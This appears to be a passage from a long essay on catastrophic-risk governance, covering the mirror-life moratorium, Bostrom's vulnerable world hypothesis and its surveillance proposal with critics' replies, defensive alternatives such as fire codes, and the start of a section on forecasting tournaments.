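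The comparison with oil understates the danger of automation in one respect. The shah fell partly because his oil workers went on strike and his soldiers stopped obeying him. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would have had neither problem, and automated surveillance would have helped him find the strike's organisers. In the earlier calculation, *s* would have been close to zero.

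### Keeping a share and a say

A public wealth fund could replace some lost wages. At a 3 per cent return, a fund needs $400,000 per person to pay everyone $12,000 a year. Norway's fund holds about that much per person. A fund for 340 million Americans would need $136 trillion, more than the value of all the companies listed on American stock exchanges. A fund on that scale would be possible only if AI made companies far more valuable, and the government would do best to acquire its shares before that happened.

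A fund alone would not keep a government accountable. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi all have enormous ones. Andersen and Ross note that such funds help oil states to smooth out falls in revenue, which protects the rulers as well as the budget. Norway's fund serves the public because voters can replace the people in charge of it. A government that lived on returns from AI shares would need its citizens less than one that taxed their wages, so elections would have to provide the accountability that once came from dependence on taxpayers.

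If citizens owned shares directly, a government would find it harder to divert the income, but people who needed money would sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply to investors who ended up controlling the companies. A ban on selling would prevent this, though the government could later change the rules, as Alaska's lawmakers have done with the dividend.

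Higher taxes on AI profits would raise money without the state owning anything. They are probably the easiest measure to start with, because governments already tax companies. For a ruler, however, this revenue would be like oil income because it would come from a handful of companies. A government that depended on them might listen to them more than to voters.

Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful. They favour stronger democratic institutions and AI tools that make ordinary workers more productive, spread widely enough that no small group controls them. This would preserve people's bargaining power instead of compensating them for losing it. The approach works only while a person with AI does better than AI alone. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often did better alone than with a human partner.

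Money and ownership matter less if a ruler can take them away by force. Legal limits on automated coercion would address this directly. A law could require human officers to approve every arrest, forbid machines to use force against crowds, and keep command of police and soldiers spread across many people, so that enough of them might refuse an unlawful order. Foreign rivals without such a law might gain a military advantage, and a determined government could break it. But that government would first have to buy the machines and dismiss the people they replaced, which would be hard to hide from a parliament or court that still had the power to stop it.

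## The call not to build mirror life

Legal limits on automated force would work best if parliaments adopted them before any ruler owned the machines. Biologists have tried to act even earlier, against an organism that nobody yet knows how to make. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror life, although some of them had hoped to do so themselves. In terms of Bostrom's urn, they think mirror life is a black ball that should not be drawn. The danger would come from an accident or misuse, not from scarcity.

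### A bacterium in the mirror

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, which have the same parts but different shapes, like left and right hands. Living things mostly use one form of each. Their proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks and their DNA of "right-handed" ones. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once. Scientists might eventually make one in a laboratory, probably starting with a bacterium.

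The warning came in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a Science article accompanied by a 299-page technical report. The article argues that living things detect and attack each other largely by shape. Immune systems recognise germs using molecules that fit parts of the germ, and those molecules would fit a mirror germ badly. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut up, the process that normally alerts the immune system, and have not reliably triggered antibodies. A mirror bacterium that entered the body through a scratch might therefore multiply unchecked. Animals and plants seem to have similar weaknesses, though biologists know less about them.

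Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might not eat it. With few natural enemies, it could spread like an invasive species. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Such infections could far exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

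This argument rests on a chain of inferences, several of which could be wrong. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. David Bikard, a synthetic biologist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, thinks that, on present evidence, it could survive, but that the environment might be toxic to it. Some chemists point out that the sugars in a bacterium vary more in handedness than its proteins do, so the immune system might respond more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to mirror proteins alone. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by organisers of a scientific meeting in Singapore, concedes that nobody can confirm some of the worst fears without making the organism.

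But refraining is justified even if the danger is quite uncertain, because a mirror organism would have so little use. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one. Suppose there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance that building it would kill 1.2 billion people, enough to reach Bostrom's threshold. The expected toll would be 1.2 million deaths, and nobody has proposed a benefit on that scale. Adamala and colleagues don't think containment solves the problem. Accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, and a version that could not survive outside would still help others make one that could.

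### From an article to a funding ban

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019.

The response so far has mostly been meetings and statements. A conference of nearly a hundred experts at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025 concluded that nobody should create mirror life and that funders should not fund it. Participants at another conference that year signed a statement against creating it unless research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief dated 9 March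 2026, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It calls for a global forum to define red lines.

These bodies did not all reach their conclusions independently. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the Science article, co-organised the Paris conference and asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. It also provides the secretariat for a Carnegie Endowment policy group that is drafting recommendations for governments. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that mainstream public agencies funded the early research, while the recent alarm is associated with philanthropies and networks concerned with human extinction. None of this makes the biology wrong, but similar statements are weaker evidence when many of the same people are involved.

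The firmest rule so far is a US policy of 20 July 2026, which classes the creation of mirror organisms as "dangerous gain-of-function" research and bars federal agencies from funding it (United States Government, 2026). Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also report any such research that someone else funds. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping every American organisation from doing this research would take further legislation.

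Britain's main public research funder has done less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In an undated question for forecasters, the RAND Forecasting Initiative said that no major international non-governmental funder, such as the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation or Pfizer, had yet adopted a specific policy on mirror life. No binding international ban exists, and a privately funded laboratory in most countries could probably start work legally.

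### How far back to draw the line

Mirror molecules are already useful. The body breaks them down slowly and its immune system mostly ignores them, so drugs that contain them can last longer. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, including etelcalcetide, which doctors give to some dialysis patients.

Adamala and colleagues want this research to continue. They would stop scientists from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and they suggest monitoring who buys certain ingredients, much as some companies already screen DNA orders. The main dispute is about work between single molecules and a complete set of parts, above all a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the machines cells use to make proteins, and a mirror one could quickly produce many potential drugs. At the American workshop in September 2025, the biochemist Andrew Ellington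 suggested that making one might be a red line. Other speakers thought that large obstacles to mirror life might remain even with a mirror ribosome, or that it was too early to choose any restrictions, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

The best-known dissenter is Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou who has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. In a commentary in Nature, Zhu (2025) agrees that a ban on creating anything dangerous to health or the environment should be uncontroversial, but he objects to restricting basic research over an organism that is far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make one large piece of mirror protein, and a cell has hundreds or thousands of kinds of components. He argues that banning alternating current long before cities had electricity would have been premature,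 and that if possibilities this remote justified a moratorium, much of physics, chemistry and computer science would need one too. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, says similarly in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that the risks deserve attention, but "we should not restrict research too early".

Zhu would have governments wait to legislate until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to pass laws and would know more by then.

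The weakness of this plan is that a law might come too late. A few months after Zhu wrote, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times does not count it as alive, and it probably falls short of Zhu's checkpoint, but the checkpoint looks closer than it did. Amodei has also argued that AI more powerful than today's could greatly shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium. The United States took 19 months after the Science article to ban federal funding for an organism that hardly anyone defends making, and a law against something profitable would probably take longer.

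### The most optimistic laboratory decides

Near-unanimous agreement would not be enough if any one laboratory could go ahead alone. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If several well-meaning people each judge whether an act would be harmful, and any of them can carry it out, the decision falls to the most optimistic, who is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

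Suppose that building a mirror bacterium would be disastrous and that twenty laboratories are able to do it. Each studies the evidence carefully but has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 per cent. The number of capable laboratories matters as much as how careful they are:

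| Laboratories able to build it | Chance that one proceeds, if each has a 5% chance of error | If each has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Real laboratories read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so their errors are not independent. If they all made the same judgement, the risk would be 5 per cent however many laboratories there were. The true risk would lie between that and the figure for independent errors.

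Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others think, for instance by holding a vote or by treating being alone in their view as a sign that they may be wrong. If the twenty laboratories voted and their errors were independent, the chance of a majority wrongly approving the work would be about one in two billion.

The curse can also work in reverse. Suppose the work is safe and useful, but any of the twenty can veto it and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is then 64 per cent. Zhu fears roughly this outcome for mirror molecules, and it is a reason to let a majority decide about the ribosome rather than give each expert a veto.

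Leo Szilard encountered the unilateralist's curse in early 1939. He asked fellow physicists not to publish evidence that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, and the others soon stopped withholding their results.

### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists had more success in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that might create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment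 for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as the dangers came to look much smaller than feared.

Both sides of the mirror-life dispute can cite Asilomar. It shows that scientists can stop voluntarily, even when a technique already works and costs little. It also supports Zhu, since the fears were exaggerated and a long ban would have delayed medicines such as bacterially produced insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982. But biologists learned that recombinant DNA was fairly safe partly by making it under containment. If Adamala and colleagues are right, a similar experiment with a mirror bacterium might be irreversible. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, raises this objection to building one to study its dangers. The Institut Pasteur suggests putting ordinary bacteria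 into a mirror-image environment instead, which should answer many of the same questions safely.

The 1974 pause was also much easier to keep than a permanent ban because it lasted only months and everyone expected a decision at the end.

### Cheap restraint

Mirror life is unusually easy to give up. Nobody sells it or has a customer for it, whereas AI companies already earn billions from the technology that some people want them to slow. Very few groups could attempt to make mirror life, since James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, estimated in an interview with 80,000 Hours that it might cost $500 million to $1 billion. The warning also came early, from people who understood the work and had a stake in it. In an article for Think Global Health, two of them put the invention 10 to 30 years away.

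Laboratories that accept the warning do not face a collective action problem, because they have little to gain by ignoring it. Building a mirror bacterium would cost a laboratory a great deal of money and endanger its own staff. Persuading laboratories of the danger therefore matters more than policing them. Because they have so little to gain, their restraint has also hardly been tested. Some researchers did abandon work they cared about, but no laboratory was close to building a mirror organism, so nobody can say how many the warning has prevented.

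Companies are more likely to seek profit from the components of mirror life than from a whole mirror organism. A company that wanted to make mirror drugs more cheaply would have a good reason to build a mirror ribosome, and its competitors would then want one too. Each improvement would lower the cost of the remaining steps towards a mirror organism and increase the number of laboratories able to take them. In the table above, increasing the number of capable laboratories from three to twenty raises the risk from 14 to 64 per cent, even if scientists are as careful as before.

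Something like this happened after Asilomar. The first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, opened in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin. NIH's rules bound only those who took its grants, and companies followed them by choice. In early 1977 a university team in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The scientists said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved DNA. The breach did no known harm, but it came less than a year after NIH issued the rules.

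Rivalry between states did more damage. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and their government had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but in the same years it was secretly building an enormous programme to use the new genetic techniques in weapons. A mirror bacterium would be much less useful as a weapon than those, because it would probably spread back to the country that released it, so a government has little reason to want one. But a government might fear that a rival was making one, and start secret research on defences that looked to other countries like an attempt to build one. Adamala and colleagues therefore want any work on countermeasures to be done openly, with scientists from many countries, and without producing mirror bacteria or their key precursors.

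## The proposal for worldwide surveillance and stronger global governance

Nick Bostrom asks what would protect civilisation from dangerous inventions in general, including ones that nobody can name in advance. If his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, he argues, the world would need two powers it now lacks. Governments would need the power to stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction, and some authority would need the power to make states cooperate even when their security was at stake. Critics reply that such powers could be more dangerous than the inventions.

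### Why restraint and goodwill fall short

Bostrom rejects the idea of stopping technological development altogether. He counts ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so a complete halt would mean an end to inventive activity almost everywhere. Nobody could enforce that, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He thinks it makes more sense to give up particular lines of research. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for easier bombs. He wants people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. This gives people more time, but it does not solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances.

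Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from the few who want to destroy civilisation. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. If the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance that 8,000 willing people are enough is log₁₀(8,000) ÷ 4, or 98 per cent. With 4,000 it is still 90 per cent.

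Motives matter more when the danger comes from a handful of states. Two nuclear rivals that got on as well as Finland and Sweden would have little reason to fear each other's missiles. But Bostrom thinks such friendship is hard to create, so he focuses on policing and governance instead.

### What each power would do

Preventive policing would deal with individuals and small groups. The police would have to stop them while they were still preparing, since some would not mind getting caught afterwards.

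Two governments that each feared a first strike would need an authority that could order both to dismantle their weapons and inspect both countries as intrusively as necessary. Better domestic policing would not protect either government from the other. Bostrom suggests that the authority might keep some nuclear weapons of its own in case a state cheated. It could also make reluctant states cut their emissions, which would not require watching everyone, because dangerous warming builds up slowly and officials can penalise polluters after the fact.

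Preventing an engineered plague might require both worldwide surveillance and stronger global governance. If a single release could kill billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. He also warns that stronger policing could worsen rivalry between states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people.

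### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with an imaginary system called the High-tech Panopticon. The original panopticon was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where guards could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately.

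Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person a year. For today's population, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year. The $140 figure is a supposition about how cheap cameras and computing may become, not an estimate of the system's current cost. Bostrom adds that the system might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

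Wrongful imprisonment could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Bostrom expects that, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Staying within that limit would require remarkable accuracy, since the system could wrongly imprison only one in 10,000 of the world's people. If it wrongly imprisoned one in a hundred, there would be about 80 million innocent prisoners, or 10,000 for each plotter.

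Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a surveillance system after a specific danger appeared. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon. He therefore considers having governments build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. As a safeguard, he suggests designing the system to work only with the permission of several independent parties. He also argues that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic.

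Bostrom presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and governance, and a stronger reason the likelier the hypothesis is. He does not say that anyone should build the panopticon, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". In practice, he would start with narrower measures, such as background checks for some laboratory staff and better tracking of biological equipment. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often misread Bostrom, who calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently terrible invention appears. This defence is mostly fair, but Bostrom also writes that a general ability to cope with such inventions would require worldwide surveillance, in some cases before the invention exists.

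### Doubts about the premise

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the danger is growing. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he writes that he has never seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. This is more plausible than it sounds, because an arsonist in a crowded theatre centuries ago could have killed as many people as the co-pilot who crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015, killing 149 others.

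However, past attacks are a poor guide to a contagious disease, because the number of deaths would no longer depend on how much the attacker could do himself. Even if the hypothesis were true, one would also expect a flat record until a black ball appeared. But Hanson is right that the record provides no evidence for the hypothesis.

Hanson's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that extreme cases may make bad policy about the future, just as lawyers warn that they make bad law. For every unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, somebody can imagine another that it would cause. Bostrom wrote almost nothing about disasters that more government would cause, on the grounds that people already know the disadvantages of surveillance and world government. Hanson replies that if new advantages are worth looking for, new disadvantages are too. He suggests some in Overcoming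 Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*: a world government might decay, forbid people to settle other planets, or be very good at pursuing bad aims. He does not oppose governance as such, but would prioritise improving how well governments work before giving them more to do.

### A government that nobody could leave

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, thinks world government could be the worst of the disasters. Writing for Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating one.

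Caplan's reasoning, from an earlier piece for Econlib (2005), is that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became freer after Mao. He thinks such regimes soften when their leaders change, and that free countries abroad constantly threaten them by showing that people can live better. Under a world government, there would be no free countries abroad. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape its policies by moving elsewhere.

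Bostrom accepts much of this. He calls a world government a single point of failure that might never allow anybody to try an alternative. In a note, he imagines rulers who could kill much of their own population because AI police would suppress any revolt and robots would replace the workers. He thinks they would usually have little reason to, since automation would also make it cheap to keep everybody comfortable.

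James Hughes, a sociologist who has favoured world government since 1978, replies more bluntly. In his talk *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) agreed that government has risks but pointed out that anarchy has them too. Caplan's 5 per cent also covers a thousand years and every route to tyranny, so it does not measure how much danger a particular treaty or inspectorate would add. Bostrom's proposed authority would have to settle only those disputes that would otherwise end in devastation, and could leave taxes and schools alone. But an authority strong enough to disarm a nuclear power could probably also dictate that country's taxes, and only the authority's own rules would prevent it from doing so.

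### Failures that no police force would catch

Some disasters might have no culprit to arrest. *The fragile world hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) adds a kind of vulnerability to Bostrom's list, in which useful and harmless inventions accumulate until society depends on so many connected systems that a shock causes a general collapse. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and the family could borrow from neighbours. A modern farm may also need satellites, imported chips and software on a distant server. Neighbouring farms depend on the same systems, so they may be unable to help if those systems fail.

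Small risks add up across the parts of a system much as they do across years. Suppose one stops whenever any part fails, and each part fails independently about once in a thousand years. The chance of a stoppage is about 0.3 per cent a year with three parts and 9.5 per cent with a hundred.

A shared supplier creates a different danger. If food, power and communications each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million. If all three depend on one supplier that fails once a century, the chance of losing all three is about one in a hundred. Such dependence can be hard to see. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

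Manheim expects firms to spend too little on resilience. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it ignores the harm its collapse would do to others. This externality makes resilience a collective action problem. Moderate precautions might even make things worse, because rarer breakdowns give people time to build larger and more interconnected systems before the next one.

His hypothesis holds only if efficiency keeps taking priority over robustness in at least one vital system, people can neither foresee the failures nor return to older methods, and the failures spread. His examples show that disruption can spread, but the carmakers recovered, and no such disruption has come near Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Engineers have also made computer networks very robust by design.

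Manheim disputes only the surveillance half of Bostrom's proposal. He argues that watching individuals would not help, but thinks that restricting some technologies and governing more effectively at the global level plausibly would. He also wants more research on technologies that make systems resilient. A worldwide surveillance system could itself add to the fragility, because if every police force relied on the same software, one faulty update could disable surveillance everywhere. A bad update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers in a similar way in July 2024.

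### Who gets to decide

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to how a small group of scholars has framed the study of existential risk. They argue that the field grew out of an unusual set of beliefs: that morality requires as much well-being as possible, that the far future matters overwhelmingly, and that humans should develop into something better. Few people hold all three. The researchers work mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and rich donors pay for much of their work. Cremer and Kemp consider it undemocratic for such a group to have so much influence over a question that concerns everyone.

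They also warn of "response risk", the danger that a remedy does more harm than good. Emergency powers are the obvious example. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, a German decree suspended civil liberties to protect the country from a supposed communist uprising, and it remained in force until 1945. The prospect of human extinction could justify almost any emergency measure for as long as the danger lasted, and in Bostrom's urn metaphor the danger never ends, because there is always another technology to invent.

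Part of this criticism does not apply to Bostrom's proposal. Wanting to avoid devastation on the scale he has in mind does not require an unusual moral theory, and the policing he describes targets acts that almost everyone rejects. But he also writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough in theory for one dominant superpower to impose protection on everyone else in an emergency. The people it protected would have had no part in that decision. Cremer and Kemp recommend letting a much wider range of people deliberate about which risks are worth taking. That would make the choice more legitimate, but it might also cause the kind of delay that Bostrom fears.

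### Comparing the two mistakes

Governments deciding whether to build the system could make either of two mistakes. They could refuse, and suffer a disaster it would have prevented. Or they could build it and end up under a lasting tyranny. Let

- *p* be the chance that some invention devastates civilisation this century if nobody builds the system,
- *e* be the share of such disasters that the system would prevent,
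- *q* be the extra chance of lasting tyranny that the system creates, and
- *D* and *T* be how bad the devastation and the tyranny would be.

Building the system reduces the expected loss if

*p* × *e* × *D* > *q* × *T*

Suppose that the system would prevent half of the disasters and that devastation and tyranny each count as a loss of 100.

| Chance of devastation (*p*) | Added chance of tyranny (*q*) | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss added |
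|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.5 | 5 |

The system looks clearly worthwhile in the top row and clearly foolish in the bottom one, and no evidence rules out either row. Nobody has ever drawn a black ball or lived under a world government, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probabilities. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, puts the chance that a world government would turn totalitarian within a century or two at "far less than 50%", which is consistent with both 2 per cent and 30 per cent.

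The harm from each outcome is as uncertain as its probability. The survivors of a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity could rebuild, whereas a tyranny that lasted a thousand years would ruin the lives of about 40 generations. If tyranny is ten times as bad as the disaster, the expected harms are equal even in the top row. If the invention would kill everyone, the case for surveillance becomes stronger again.

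Governments could also wait for a warning before building the system. If *w* is the chance that a warning will come early enough, building now prevents additional disasters only when no such warning comes, and the left side of the inequality shrinks to *p* × *e* × (1 − *w*) × *D*. With *w* at 80 per cent, the loss avoided in the middle row falls from 5 to 1. Bostrom's argument about the blogger amounts to a claim that *w* is low, but neither he nor anyone else gives a figure.

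The comparison is more useful for judging less drastic measures. A precaution that adds almost nothing to the risk of tyranny can be worth taking even if *p* is small, so people who disagree about the hypothesis might still agree to adopt it. Most of the alternatives to the panopticon are meant to add almost nothing to that risk.

### Checks that reveal only violations

One approach is to monitor dangerous activities without learning anything else about the people involved. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, notes that surveillance has been important for safety from fires, in aviation and with nuclear materials, but that it gives the watchers power over the watched. He wants mathematics or physics to limit that power, so that nobody has to trust an authority to restrain itself. He thinks nobody yet understands how to do this in general, though he finds several techniques promising.

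Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them. A service that screens DNA orders, for example, could compare an encrypted order with a list of dangerous sequences and learn only whether there was a match, which would keep the customer's research private.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They need to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but its owner will not let them see the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing the object with a warhead known to be genuine. Neutrons fired through a warhead would leave a pattern on a set of detectors that reveals its design, so the owner first loads the detectors with the reverse of that pattern. Every detector then shows the same total if the warhead is genuine, and the totals are uneven if it is fake.

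The owner might try to load one set of detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the known warhead and which on the object being checked. An owner who cheats has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round, and about a 0.1 per cent chance over ten rounds.

These methods work only when people can specify a violation in advance. Inspectors can check the warheads a state has declared but cannot find those it has hidden, and a screening service can recognise only the sequences on its list. Nobody could write such a list for inventions that do not exist yet, which is why Bostrom's panopticon would have to monitor everything. Someone must also control the list. If a government could secretly add to the list used by a similar system for screening messages, it could search for dissidents as easily as for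 terrorists.

### Defences and fire codes

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people should speed up technologies that favour defence. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. His proposal resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin places more emphasis on defences that do not require anyone to take charge.

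Filters and ventilation could stop a deliberately released airborne disease without anyone having to identify the attacker. If each infected person would normally infect three others, preventing 70 per cent of infections would reduce that number to 0.9 on average, and the outbreak would die out. Preventing 60 per cent would reduce it to 1.2, and the disease would keep spreading, though more slowly. Filters would do nothing against a disease that spread through food or water. But they would also prevent ordinary flu, so they could be worth buying even if no attack ever came.

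Some defences can themselves increase the danger, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile shields during the Cold War. There may also be weapons that no defence can stop. In his 2024 essay, Nielsen calls these "dominant recipes for ruin" and thinks the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

Nielsen's 2026 essay makes a broader case for changing the surroundings instead of the dangerous tool. People prevent fires by using materials that burn slowly, installing alarms and sprinklers, and enforcing building codes, rather than by making matches safe. Nielsen reports that the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, or about $940 per person, nearly seven times the supposed price of the panopticon. But smoke alarms do not record who was in the room, and thousands of local authorities enforce the codes, so a tyrant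 could not control the system by capturing a single office.

Nielsen thinks companies that try to make AI models safe are making the same mistake as someone trying to invent a safe match. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 128,000 genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This made the model bad at designing such viruses, but the developers released it openly, and Nielsen expects that further training could easily undo the precaution. The underlying problem is that the same knowledge of biology can be used for both medicine and weapons. He would rather make buildings resistant to disease. He credits Carl Shulman with the observation that high-containment laboratory space costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco, so a rich society could afford to secure its buildings if biological disasters became common.

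Companies will not supply enough of this safety by themselves. Nielsen observes that they do well when customers can see the harm at once. Deaths per airline passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Companies do badly when the harm is slow or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. The blogger nescio13 (2026) replies in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* that even aviation safety depends on public institutions that certify aircraft and investigate crashes. This dependence strengthens the case for fire codes, but it also means that dispersed safety needs a good deal of collective decision-making.

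Lack of time may be the greatest difficulty. Nielsen imagines all the technological dangers of the twentieth century, from hydrogen bombs to the ozone hole, arriving in 1901, with an equally hard set arriving every year after that. He believes AI could speed up discovery enough to produce something similar. nescio13 is a little more hopeful, because governments did handle several of those dangers at once. But they were helped by a few superpowers that could tell everyone else what to do, and that arrangement is closer to Bostrom's remedy than to a fire code.

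Fire codes also developed in response to fires. London began to require brick and stone buildings after the fire of 1666 destroyed most of the old city, and builders elsewhere could learn from its mistakes because their own cities were still standing. A disease that spread worldwide within weeks would leave no unaffected city to learn from the others. Nielsen admits that nobody has a complete programme for supplying safety in time, and he wants people to start developing ideas that governments could use after a first, smaller disaster.

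## Forecasting tournaments as a guide to risk and to policy

The choice about Bostrom's surveillance system depended on the probabilities of devastation and of lasting tyranny, and nobody had a good estimate of either. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to produce such estimates by asking many people how likely precisely defined events are, then scoring the answers once the outcomes are known. The results can help people compare very different dangers, and a government could use the same methods to judge its own plans.

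### Scoring a probability

Most tournaments use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In its simplest form, one forecast scores

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast three events:

| Event | Happened? | Anna's forecast | Anna's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
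|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire by June | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Government loses election | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Trade treaty signed | No | 40% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | | 0.30 |

Two of Ben's forecasts were almost perfect, but one confident mistake gave him a worse overall score than someone who answers 50 per cent to every question and always scores 0.25.

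Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score, where lower is better. If Anna believes an event is 70 per cent likely and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100 per cent to sound decisive, she can expect 0.3. She always gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

### What the spies paid for

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics. Five research teams competed. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to forecast alone or in teams, with or without training.

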